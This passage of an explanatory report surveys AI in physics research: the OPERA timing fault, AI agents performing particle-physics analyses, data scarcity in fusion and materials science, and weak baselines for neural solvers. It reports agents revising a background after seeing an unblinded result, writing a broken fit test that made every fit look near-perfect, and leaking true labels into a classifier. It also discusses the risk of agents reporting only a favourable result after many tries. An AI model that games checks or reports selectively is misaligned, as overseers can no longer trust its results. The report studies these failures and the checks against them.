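Fits to the same film's data give a transition temperature of 2.21, 2.31 or 2.45 K, depending on where the fit begins and ends. With many readings, the scatter in each slope might be 0.01, which corresponds to about 0.005 K. An agent that reported 2.450 ± 0.005 K would be wrong by 30 times its stated uncertainty.

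The quality of the fit does little to reveal the problem. In the highest range, near the temperature where the slope comes out as 3, the voltage rises 37-fold while the curve stays within about 8% of the straight line. The qubit-calibrating agent in Beijing accepted any fit that explained more than 90% of the variation in the data, and the fits in all three ranges here would pass.

A careful analyst would plot the slope at each current, look for a stretch where it stays constant, and fit only there. They would vary the ends of the range, see how far the answer shifts, and include that shift in the uncertainty. They might also check the answer with a different method, such as measuring how the film's resistance at very small currents disappears as it cools. All of this is easy to code, but an agent first has to suspect that the range matters. If it stopped its sweep at 1 µA, it doesn't have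 the data to find out.

### A loose cable that looked like a discovery

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent the neutrinos 730 km through the Earth to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in 2.44 milliseconds, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than that.

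The team could not time individual neutrinos from start to finish, because CERN fired protons in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds and any proton in a burst might have produced a given neutrino. Instead, they added up the shapes of the proton bursts and shifted that pattern along the arrival times until the two matched best. In the final analysis, with 15,223 neutrinos, the statistical error was only 7.4 ns.

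According to Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal neutrino result*, the OPERA collaboration put its confidence in its faster-than-light neutrino result at "6σ", or a one-in-a-billion chance of a statistical fluke. Like any stated uncertainty, that figure did not account for faults that nobody suspected. OPERA's spokesperson said in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) that after many months of checks "we have not found any instrumental effect" that could explain the result. The collaboration published the anomaly and asked other physicists to look for the mistake.

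The mistake was a badly connected optical fibre. The 8.3 km fibre carried a time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the experiment's master clock underground. The poor connection let less light through, so the electrical pulse at the far end rose more slowly and took longer to trigger the detecting circuit. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain in the final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that this delayed the clock's reset by 73.2 ns. Because the clock was reset late, its readings were too low, and every neutrino appeared to arrive too early.

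The team found a second fault. The master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made events look later by up to 74 ns over the 0.6 seconds between resets and offset part of the cable's effect. After correcting both errors, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a statistical error of 7.4 ns and a systematic error of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed of light.

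### Why the first checks missed it

The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and again, by a different method, in 2007. The two results agreed to within a nanosecond, and both were correct at the time. The connection went bad around August 2008, before the team collected any of the data in the analysis, and nobody measured the delay again until December 2011. The team then took until the middle of February to trace the extra 73 ns to the connector.

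One check made the result look stronger. In autumn 2011, CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, so each neutrino had a precise starting time. OPERA recorded about 20 of these neutrinos and found the same early arrival, which ruled out a mistake in how the team had matched the long bursts. But the same faulty clock timed these neutrinos, so the test could not reveal the fault.

The next two checks did not depend on OPERA's clock alone. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, had its own timing system and recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses. According to CERN, all seven arrived at a time consistent with the speed of light.

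The other check used muons, particles produced by cosmic rays. A few travel almost horizontally through a valley near Gran Sasso and cross both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. If one detector's clock shifts, the apparent time between the two crossings shifts too. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 such muons, recorded over about 1,200 days of running, to show that OPERA's clock was off from August 2008 until December 2011.

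An agent given only OPERA's neutrino data would have got the same wrong answer, even if it had repeated the analysis perfectly. But much of the muon evidence had been in the two experiments' records for years. Comparing such records is slow, tedious work that agents do cheaply, and an agent with access to both archives might have found the shift before the announcement. A person or agent would first have had to realise that horizontal muons could test a clock, and a person would still have had to go underground to fix the connector.

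### Agents that analyse particle collisions

Particle physics is a good place to test whether agents can do a whole analysis, because experiments have released real data and published the results. A typical analysis takes years. Physicists select the collisions they want, estimate how many unwanted ones also pass the selection, use simulations to correct for what the detector misses, list every systematic error they can think of, and fit a model.

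In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a short request, such as measuring the properties of the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak force. Their software, JFC, contains written guidance on how physicists usually organise an analysis, but no plan for a particular one. The agents chose the method, wrote the code, estimated the errors and wrote a long report. Each analysis took about ten hours, including pauses when the subscription reached its usage limit.

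The agents completed six analyses. Five used old data from ALEPH, a detector at LEP, the collider that preceded CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and one used data from CMS at the LHC. Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the resulting numbers with published values. These are five of them, with the difference in units of the combined uncertainty:

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Difference |
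|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 |
| Width of the Z (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 |
| Share of Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 |
| Higgs decays to tau particles, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

Eight of the nine agree within two units, but mostly because the agents' uncertainties are large. Their uncertainty is 13 times the published one for the Z mass and 16 times for the bottom-quark share. The Higgs result is only about one unit from zero, so it doesn't show whether these decays happen. The public data are incomplete, though. The Higgs analysis had only part of the original data, and calibrations that the original teams relied on are often missing.

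The agents' value for the Z width was off by 1.8%, although its stated uncertainty was only 0.5%. Physicists measure the width by running the collider at energies slightly above and below the peak in Z production and seeing how quickly the number of collisions that make a Z falls off. If the selection keeps a smaller share of events at some energies than at others, the peak looks narrower or wider than it is. The agents corrected for this imperfectly, and their report identified that as the likely cause of the error. Without a published value for comparison, a physicist would not have known that the error was larger than the stated uncertainty.

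The team then repeated the Higgs analysis with an agent running GPT-5.5 and with Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.5 agent's value was near or somewhat above the theoretical one, while Fable 5's was slightly below zero. All three agents analyzed the same collisions, so much of the spread probably comes from choices in the analysis, just as the choice of range changed the BKT temperature. The team ran each model only once, so we can't tell from these results which model is best.

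### What people checked and what went wrong

JFC relies mostly on other agents to check the analyst agent's work. One reviewing agent sees only the request and the report, and judges the report as an outside physicist would. Another checks the work line by line against the written conventions, and a program looks for impossible values such as negative event counts. An arbiter decides whether the analysis can continue. All the language-model roles use Opus 4.8, so the reviewers probably miss many of the same errors as the analyst.

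Until near the end, the agents work only with simulated data and with real data from outside the region where the signal would appear. They then test the method on a random 10% of the signal data, and the software stops until a physicist approves using the rest. This is the only decision that people must make. Large collaborations hold back data in this way, which is called blinding, so that nobody can adjust the method, even unconsciously, to get the answer they expect.

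The Higgs analysis shows how hard it is to keep that protection. The first result from the real data was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then found that it had guessed the size of a background from top quarks, with an arbitrary 35% uncertainty, instead of using its own earlier measurement, which was about a third lower than the simulation. After the correction, the result was 1.20, close to the expected value of 1.

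A measured background is better than a guessed one, so the correction was right. But the agent made it after seeing an answer that looked too low. If the first answer had been 1.0, the agent might never have looked for a fault. Human analysts face the same temptation, so blinding rules normally discourage changes after analysts have seen the result. For the same reason, it is important to report both values, as Moreno and colleagues do.

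A test the agent wrote to check how well the model fitted the data was also broken. It gave nearly every fit a probability of about 0.99, which is almost perfect. A test like that is worse than none because it gives people a reason to stop looking for problems. The agent eventually replaced it with a standard test, which gave 0.065, a narrow pass.

The reviewing agents did catch some serious mistakes. One ALEPH analysis measured the Lund plane, a map, by angle and momentum, of how the spray of particles from a quark splits. Moreno and colleagues believe this was the first such measurement in collisions between electrons and positrons. The first draft claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations "at high significance", but the reviewing agents found that the agent had oversimplified how errors were shared between different parts of the map.

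Suppose a map has 100 cells, each uncertain by 3%, and the data lie 3% above the simulation in every cell. If the errors are independent, the average over all the cells is uncertain by only 0.3%, so the disagreement is ten times the uncertainty. If all the cells share one error, the average is uncertain by the full 3%, and the disagreement is not significant. The revised Lund plane report dropped the claim.

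Moreno and colleagues say the agents' most typical weakness was to identify a problem correctly, write it down as a limitation, and then not fix it. The physicists examined only two of the six analyses closely and say they have not vetted the others to the standard of their own published work.

### More supervision and a hidden answer

Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline*, kept people more involved. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild a published neural network that distinguishes sprays of particles produced by top quarks from ordinary sprays, using a public set of simulated collisions. The agent proposed a plan of about ten steps, and a physicist approved the work at agreed checkpoints.

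All three attempts reproduced the published accuracy of 93.7% to within 0.1 percentage points. The most sensitive measure varied more. It is the number of ordinary sprays the network rejects for each one it wrongly accepts when it keeps 30% of the top quarks. The published value was 1,262 ± 49, and the three attempts produced 1,278, 1,188 and 1,147. Each attempt took about a working day and 9 to 31 messages from the physicist, about half of them routine, such as telling the agent to save its work.

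A physicist wrote a separate program to load saved networks from the attempts and measure their performance, so the team did not rely on the agent's own checks. This was sensible because an early version of the agent's code could give the network the answer. The public data file includes an entry that identifies the true particle behind each spray, and the code could feed that entry to the network as if it were an ordinary measured particle.

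Automated tests did not catch the problem. In the final attempts, the agents wrote about 100 tests that ran 99% of the main code, but such tests check whether the code does what its author intended, and the author didn't know that the entry was special. A physicist would become suspicious as soon as the network scored close to 100%.

Other groups divide the work differently. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), which also uses LEP data, physicists reviewed the agent's output at every step and made all the physics decisions. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), an agent first rebuilt a known result, under instructions not to tune its work to the published numbers, and then explored an open question. The researchers say their study doesn't show that an agent can choose all the relevant systematic errors or certify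 a complete analysis.

An LHC physicist is more optimistic in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), writing that as of August, AI systems were still worse than a competent researcher at extracting physics from data, but the gap was "not very wide". The results above roughly support this for standard analyses. They provide less evidence about analyses that need a new method or use data from a detector that nobody yet understands well.

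### Deciding which errors matter

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, point out that physicists have no equivalent of mathematicians' proof-checking software for their analyses, whose correctness is a matter of probability and often becomes clear only later. They also warn that checking an agent's analysis can be as hard as writing one.

The first suggestion is to ask where in the analysis the AI is used. Some mistakes only waste data. If a network that picks out interesting collisions keeps 60% of them when a better one would keep 80%, the experiment needs about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same precision, assuming equal background. The result is still valid if the physicists know the figure is 60%. If they believe it is 80%, the answer is wrong by a quarter, however much data they collect. So people should spend most of their effort on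 the quantities that enter the final calculation, such as efficiencies, backgrounds and the list of systematic errors.

Their second concern is agents that search for a good result. Grosso and colleagues say that agents should optimise an analysis only on simulated events and save the real data for the final test. This matters more for agents than for people because agents can try so many versions. Random scatter produces an excess of three standard deviations, which particle physicists call "evidence", about once in 740 attempts. An agent that tried 500 independent ways of selecting the data would have a roughly even chance of finding such an excess in pure noise. If it reported only that one, readers would not know about the other attempts. Researchers can correct for this if they have a complete log of what the agent tried, or they can test the most promising idea on fresh data.

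Physicists often estimate an error by running the analysis with two different simulators and taking the difference, but Grosso and colleagues note that nature may not match either one. For the Lund plane, the agents could not make even this estimate, because only one set of simulated ALEPH collisions includes the full detector.

### What adequate checking would involve

The most direct test of an analysis is to give it data with a known answer. Physicists can add an artificial signal of known size and check whether the analysis recovers it, then run the same code on data with no signal. JFC requires the first test before anyone looks at the real result. The second would have shown that GPT-6 Astra's cosmology program always found a signal.

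Moreno and colleagues propose that collaborations write explicit rules for reviewing AI-produced work. Their examples include having someone reproduce the key results with independently written code, comparing the agent's selections with published ones, and automatically rerunning known analyses to see whether the answers change. They also want benchmarks that test the whole analysis on real data with known answers.

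Reprogramming an analysis independently can reveal an error only if the second version doesn't share it. For the Higgs result, a second statistical program reproduced the fit point by point, which is good evidence that the agent did the arithmetic correctly. But the second program used the same selected events and background estimates, so it could not reveal an error in either. A new program that started from the raw file might well have caught the hidden answer in Birk's data, but not OPERA's cable fault, because the wrong times were already in the file.

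How much checking a result needs depends on the claim. To reproduce a known result, an evaluation program that the agent did not write and a comparison with the published number may be enough. For a new measurement of an ordinary quantity, physicists should also test the analysis with planted signals, vary choices such as the fitting range, record any changes made after unblinding, and have someone who knows the detector review the list of systematic errors. They should repeat the important calibrations after taking the data as well as before, since OPERA's were correct when the team made them but wrong later.

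A claim that contradicts established physics needs a second apparatus, or at least a second clock. An agent can help design that test and analyse its data, but having another agent read the same files can't replace the test. People also have to take responsibility for the result, which Moreno and colleagues insist on even though their agents did nearly all the work.

The Lund plane measurement has not yet been independently confirmed. Moreno and colleagues call it a candidate for other physicists to examine, because they have no earlier measurement to compare it with. DELPHI, another detector at LEP, recorded the same kind of collisions with different hardware, and its data are public. The team has already run a Lund plane analysis on them with an older model, but does not present the numbers as validated. If a separate group analysed the DELPHI data with its own code and got the same map,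 the result would be much less likely to come from a fault in the ALEPH detector or in the agents' analysis.

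## Fields without large clean datasets

Much of physics has no datasets as large and clean as the LEP collider's archives. The lack of such data most affects specialised models, which learn one task from one kind of data. The reasons for poor data differ from field to field.

### What a model does with too few examples

A specialised model learns how outputs depend on inputs, and every extra input multiplies the number of situations its examples have to cover. An apparatus with six settings, each with ten levels that matter, has a million combinations, and a thousand examples cover a tenth of a percent of them. The model has to estimate the rest from nearby examples. A wrong example distorts its estimates for all the cases nearby, so the examples need to be reliable as well as numerous.

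Rules learned from data work badly under distribution shift, when new cases differ from the training data. Suppose a program is trained on pendulums with strings between 0.8 and 1.2 metres long and learns the rule T = 1 + L, with the period in seconds and the length in metres. The rule is accurate to about 0.3% over that range, but for a 4-metre string it gives 5.0 seconds instead of the true 4.0. If the program estimates its uncertainty from how well it fitted the training data, as programs often do, it will report the wrong answer as accurate to about 0.3%.

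A model may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in one laboratory for reasons unrelated to the physics. If a laboratory filmed all its long pendulums in a stairwell, a video model could do well by recognising the stairwell's lighting. Revealing the problem would take data from a second laboratory, because the shortcut would also work on new videos from the first.

### Predicting disruptions on a new machine

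In a tokamak, the plasma sometimes escapes its magnetic confinement within a fraction of a second, exposing the machine to its heat and to large electromagnetic forces. Physicists call this a disruption. Existing tokamaks can tolerate some disruptions, but ITER, the much larger one under construction in France, has to keep them below 1% of runs at full power. ITER therefore needs a predictor that works before the machine has produced any disruptions to train it on.

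Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, tried this with two Chinese machines. They trained a neural network on 2,093 runs of EAST and tested it on J-TEXT, which is a little over half the size. Warning signs develop over a time that scales as

τ = a²/η,

where a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section and η is its resistivity. This is more than 500 milliseconds on EAST and about 25 on J-TEXT, so the team gave the network 125 milliseconds of signal from EAST and 25 from J-TEXT.

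The last column of the table averages the share of disruptions caught and the share of safe runs left alone. This average does not come from the study, and random guessing would score 50% on it.

| Network and test | Disruptions caught | Safe runs with a false alarm | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on EAST | 91% | 10% | 91% | 90.5% |
| Same network on J-TEXT | 99% | 91% | 26% | 54% |
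| With pre-training, on J-TEXT | 79% | 56% | 50% | 61.5% |
| Plus simulated J-TEXT signals | 92% | 73% | 39% | 59.5% |
| Plus adapted simulated signals | 69% | 45% | 57% | 62% |

Accuracy is misleading here because 1,300 of the 1,596 J-TEXT runs were safe, so a program that never raised an alarm would score 81%. By a fairer average, the network that did well on EAST was barely better than chance on J-TEXT. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had taken a shortcut by learning the noise of EAST's own sensors.

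Pre-training helped the network. Before it was given any labelled disruptions, it learned to match magnetic signals with the X-ray and other readings from the same moment, using 18 million short stretches of EAST data.

To replace the missing data, the team simulated J-TEXT's plasma and calculated what its sensors would record. Used directly, these signals made the predictor worse because they were too clean. The team then kept the timing of each simulated signal but gave it the typical strength at each frequency found in real EAST data. Liu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, but the average of the two rates rose by only half a point. The network mostly became more reluctant to raise alarms, true or false. The team had few of these simulations because they take a lot of computing, and more might help.

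ITER will be a harder step than J-TEXT because its fusion reactions will heat the plasma from within, which may cause disruptions that no existing machine has recorded.

### Collisions that nobody can label

The Large Hadron Collider produces plenty of data, but nobody can be certain whether a top quark or an ordinary gluon started a given spray of particles in a real collision. Physicists therefore train classifiers on simulated collisions, where the answer is known, and apply them to real ones, so differences between the two can cause errors.

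How much simulation errors matter depends on which features a classifier uses. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which type of quark produced each jet (a spray of particles). The ALEPH simulation gets some features noticeably wrong, including the number of photons and neutral hadrons (uncharged particles made of quarks) per jet and the rate at which particles lose energy in the detector. The classifier's scores for bottom and charm quarks were nearly the same in simulation and real data, but its scores for strange quarks differed more because they rely on those features.

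Physicists can sometimes measure a classifier's efficiency from real data alone. A Z boson that decays to bottom quarks produces two of them, which fly apart and each create a spray of particles. If a share R of Z decays go to bottom quarks and the classifier identifies each bottom quark's spray with probability ε, it will mark a fraction εR of all sprays, and both sprays in a fraction ε²R of events. If we ignore false identifications, dividing the second fraction by the first gives ε. With R = 0.216 and ε = 0.30, the fractions are 6.5% and 1.9%. An analyst who instead used a simulated ε of 0.33 would get R = 0.196, which is 9% too low.

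Many searches have no such pairs. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* lists other options. Physicists can include deliberately distorted simulations in the training data, or stop the classifier from depending on features that are likely to be wrong, though this usually makes it less sensitive. Often the best choice is to give the network the size of the distortion as an extra input, so that it learns how its output should change with it.

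Domain adaptation, a method from image recognition, trains a network until its internal features look the same for simulated and unlabelled real data. But *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) found that the standard version pulls the measured spectrum towards the one assumed in the simulation.

Suppose a network is trained to classify simulated and real events, with a penalty if the proportions it assigns differ between the two sets. If half of the simulated events are type A but only 30% of the real ones are, a perfect classifier would incur the penalty. To avoid it, the network has to label half of the real events type A, so it mislabels at least a fifth of them. The physicist then measures 50% type A in the real data, which is the proportion used in the simulation.

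### Materials that depend on how they were made

In the study of new materials, including superconductors, one chemical formula can correspond to several different solids, depending on how researchers heated, cooled and handled the sample.

Three public databases each list about 100,000 new compounds that computers predict to be stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The calculations assume absolute zero and perfect order, with each element in its own positions in the crystal. In a real solid, two elements can share the same positions at random, which chemists call disorder.

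High temperatures favour disorder in crystals. If two elements mix equally on half of a crystal's sites, the entropy of mixing lowers the free energy at 1,000 °C by about 38 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. Many predicted compounds are more stable than their competitors by less than 20 meV per atom, so this entropy, which the databases leave out, can easily determine what forms.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 of the predicted compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc:

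| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| An ordered crystal, with the predicted structure or a slightly less stable one | 8 |
| A disordered version of the prediction | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

The team later found, through a more thorough literature search, that three of the eight successes were already known. Three of the 34 came from a list of predicted superconductors. One of those three formed, and it was already known.

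The results depended on how the samples had been treated. Heating for a week at 1,000 °C raised the share of the intended compound in several samples but did not produce the predicted order in others. One alloy of palladium, copper and germanium gave one X-ray pattern on a cut face and a different one after grinding. A model trained on a table of formulas and outcomes would have no information about these effects.

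Other groups' results have varied widely. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, one team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a chemical family that chemists understand well, while another failed to make any of its 15 sulfides and selenides. So a success rate in one part of chemistry is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### What the A-Lab had made

The best-known dispute about such predictions concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, takes X-ray patterns of the results and uses software to identify the products. In November 2023 its team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

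The disagreement is mostly about how to read an X-ray pattern. Order usually adds extra lines to the pattern, and their strength depends on how different the two elements are. In a simple crystal with equal numbers of two elements, which have Z₁ and Z₂ electrons per atom, the extra lines have a strength of roughly

(Z₁ − Z₂)²/(Z₁ + Z₂)²

relative to the main ones. For aluminium and iron this is 11%, which is easy to see. For iron and cobalt it is 0.04%, which is lost in the noise. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether two of their own compounds were ordered for this reason.

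Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. About two thirds of its products were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as ordered versions. The software adjusted a model of the expected crystal until it matched the measured pattern. An ordered model has more adjustable numbers than a disordered one, so it can fit at least as well even when the material is disordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to show that known materials explain the data less well.

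In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team acknowledge that "new" meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, stood by 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. But Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the 36 include partly disordered versions of the targets.

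A later check supports the critics on novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) found that 22 of 35 reported successes had a disordered relative already in the literature. For 16 of the 22, a computer search found the same relative that Leeman and colleagues had identified by hand.

The robots clearly made something in most cases, so the dispute is about how to label the products. Depending on who analyses the patterns, the same 17 days of work provide a training set with about 40 new materials or none. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, recommends that future campaigns confirm each product with a second, independent kind of measurement.

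### Turbulence and weak baselines

Physicists know the equations for fluids and many plasmas, but solving them can take an enormous amount of computing. Halving the grid spacing in a three-dimensional simulation requires eight times as many points and usually twice as many time steps, so 16 times the computing. Simulating turbulence requires a fine grid because turbulence contains swirls of very different sizes. Researchers hope a neural network can learn from a limited number of simulations and then produce more with little computing.

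*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning beat a standard method on fluid equations and related ones, and found that 60 had used a weak baseline.

The papers made two common mistakes. One was to compare a rough neural solution with a very accurate standard one. A standard solver can also run much faster if it is allowed to be rough. In two dimensions, using a quarter as many grid points per side cuts the computing by about 64 times. The other mistake was to compare with a slow standard method when a much faster one existed. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven of them. Here are four of the ten:

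| Equation | Reported speed of the neural method | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, another method | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Transport in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

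Newer work has addressed part of the problem. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, compared eight neural solvers with standard solvers that were only as accurate as the network. They then calculated how many simulations someone would have to run before the network repaid its cost:

N = B/(C_standard − C_neural).

B is the computing time spent on generating training data and training the network, and the two C values are the times per simulation. The standard solver takes 0.0435 seconds at full accuracy on one of the simple flow problems tested. A network that took 8,000 seconds to prepare and no time to run would need about 184,000 simulations to make up its preparation time, and more if compared with a faster, less accurate solver. In the tests, the networks typically needed hundreds of thousands of runs to do this on simple problems, but only a few thousand on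 flows past several obstacles, which take far longer to simulate.

*Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) found the same pattern in November. The standard solver was about 36 times faster than the network on simple two-dimensional problems, but the network was about three times faster on the most computationally demanding three-dimensional one. So neural solvers probably help with hard problems, though by much less than the early papers suggested. Zhang and colleagues also found that the networks made larger errors as the problems got harder.

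Weak baselines are still used. *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (2025) reports a speed-up of nearly 225 times over COMSOL, a commercial package built to handle almost any engineering problem. The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns against comparing a network trained for one equation with such general software.

### The experiments nobody published

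McGreivy and Hakim also looked at how often researchers report negative results. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes trying physics-informed neural networks as a doctoral student at Princeton. These networks learn a solution to an equation by reducing how much it violates that equation, and a famous paper had shown them working on a set of textbook problems. McGreivy got a plausible answer for a very simple plasma equation only after long tuning, and he never got one for a slightly harder equation. A friend at another university had also failed. McGreivy presented his failure only as a poster at an obscure conference, and two years passed before anyone published a paper on how the method fails.

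For a person this wastes time, but for a model it can make the right answer impossible to learn. Consider the temperature at which two powders start to react. An experiment that heats them to 800 °C and gets a product shows only that the starting temperature is below 800 °C, and one that fails at 600 °C shows that it is probably above 600 °C. A standard statistical model gives the chance of a reaction at temperature T as

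P = Φ((ln T − μ)/σ),

where Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, e^μ is the typical starting temperature and σ is the spread. If every experiment in the data succeeded, lowering μ always makes the data more probable, so the best fit puts the starting temperature at absolute zero. Failures are what stop the estimate from falling.

Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) write in *The Precursor Genome* that the literature on making materials "overwhelmingly reports only successful routes". Some failures produce no measurement. In the tests for *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), 8 of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their crucibles that the team could not examine them.

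### Building in known physics

One remedy is to build known physics into the model so that it needs less data. A program given the rule that a pendulum's period grows as √L has only one number to learn, so one measurement of a 1-metre pendulum is enough to predict a period of 4.0 seconds for a 4-metre one. This works as long as the built-in law still holds in the new conditions.

For complicated systems the results are mixed. McGreivy's experience shows that adding the equation to the training is not enough. The method with the 225-fold speed-up builds in physics so that it can forecast conditions outside its training range, but that comparison uses simulated flows, not measurements. The simulated J-TEXT signals also add known physics, but when Liu and colleagues tested them on real data from an unfamiliar machine, the gain was close to zero.

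Simple physical quantities worked better in chemistry. Walters and colleagues, in *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), trained a model of the kind described above on three inputs: the lowest temperature at which either powder melts or breaks down, the ratio of the two melting points, and the calculated energy of the reaction. Adding 29 more quantities, which a language model helped devise, did not improve it. On 26 reactions whose starting temperatures came from a different technique, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for the usual rule of thumb. This is a success on real data, but 26 reactions can't show how well the model works outside the 46 ingredients it learned from.

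### Physics foundation models

A foundation model first trains on a large, varied dataset and then adapts to a particular task with less data. In physics, the first dataset usually consists of simulations of many equations. The idea is that a model trained on many kinds of flow will need few examples of a new one.

Four of the eight networks that Zhang and colleagues tested were foundation models. Some of these had among the lowest errors on flows past obstacles, but a smaller network trained from scratch was the most efficient there at the largest budget, even though the comparison favoured the foundation models by not counting their original training. When every model had the same training budget, the largest Poseidon model did worse than the smaller ones on all but one problem.

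These tests used only simulated data and included no cases outside the training range, so they cannot show whether the models transfer to a real laboratory. *RINO* (2025) applies a similar idea to particle collisions, pre-training a network on unlabelled sprays of particles before training it on labelled simulations. In practice the unlabelled sprays would come from the collider, but the test used a second simulation instead. That is a fair first step, since two simulators do disagree, but they may share errors that real data would expose.

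The pre-trained disruption predictor is smaller than most foundation models and learned from a single machine, but it has been tested on real data from another. Pre-training helped on the J-TEXT tokamak, but the predictor still raised too many false alarms for any operator to use.

### Shared data and recorded failures

The A-Lab team has now produced the kind of dataset the literature lacks. For *The Precursor Genome*, the robots heated 1,035 pairs drawn from 46 common powders for an hour each and recorded every outcome, including 35 samples the team could not analyse, some because they turned liquid or clay-like. Software analysed the X-ray patterns and a person checked every analysis, which answers one of the main criticisms of the laboratory's earlier work.

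The robots set temperatures by Tammann's rule, which says that powders start to react at about two thirds of the lowest melting point among them. Only 25% of the pairs the team could analyse formed a product containing both ingredients. The rule may work somewhat better than this figure suggests, because the furnaces ran in batches and the team rounded each temperature down to the nearest 100 °C. When the lowest melting point was 891 °C, for example, the rule gave 594 °C but the robots heated the mixture to 500 °C.

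The reaction model that beat the rule was trained on these 1,000 usable outcomes, about three quarters of them failures, and on 866 reactions from published papers. This is good evidence that recorded failures are useful, because pass-or-fail results were enough to predict temperatures that somebody else would have to measure carefully. The success was still modest, since the model explained only about 30% of the variation among the 26 test reactions.

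Other fields have begun to share data in the same way. *TokaMark* (2026) is a common benchmark for models of MAST, a British tokamak. A shared dataset from one machine lets groups compare their models fairly, but they can't use it to detect shortcuts that work only on that machine. McGreivy would like funders to set challenge problems modelled on CASP, a competition in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before anyone has published them. Because entrants don't have the answers, they can't tune their methods to the test or leave out the cases that went badly.

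Di Gianluca and colleagues also published their failures, which suggest a way to choose better targets. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted chance of disorder, a lower energy than their competitors in one of the databases, and a crystal structure that calculations showed to be stable against atomic vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered crystal, and none of the other 23 did. But the team found this pattern after seeing the results, and the model that predicts disorder was trained on compounds that people had already made. The team says the strongest test would be on compositions that nobody has examined.

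## What the gaps mean for scientific progress

AI speeds up the thinking and computing in a physics project far more than the building and measuring. The overall speedup therefore depends on how much of the project's time goes to each.

### One slow step

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out what happens when only part of a job gets faster, and the formula that expresses his argument now carries his name. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

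S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 days of thinking and computing and 60 of building and measuring. If AI makes the thinking and computing ten times faster, they take 4 days, the project takes 64, and S = 1/0.64 = 1.56. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the other 60 days, so the project could never go more than 100/60 = 1.67 times faster. The table shows the speed-up for different projects:

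| Share spent thinking and computing | AI 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |

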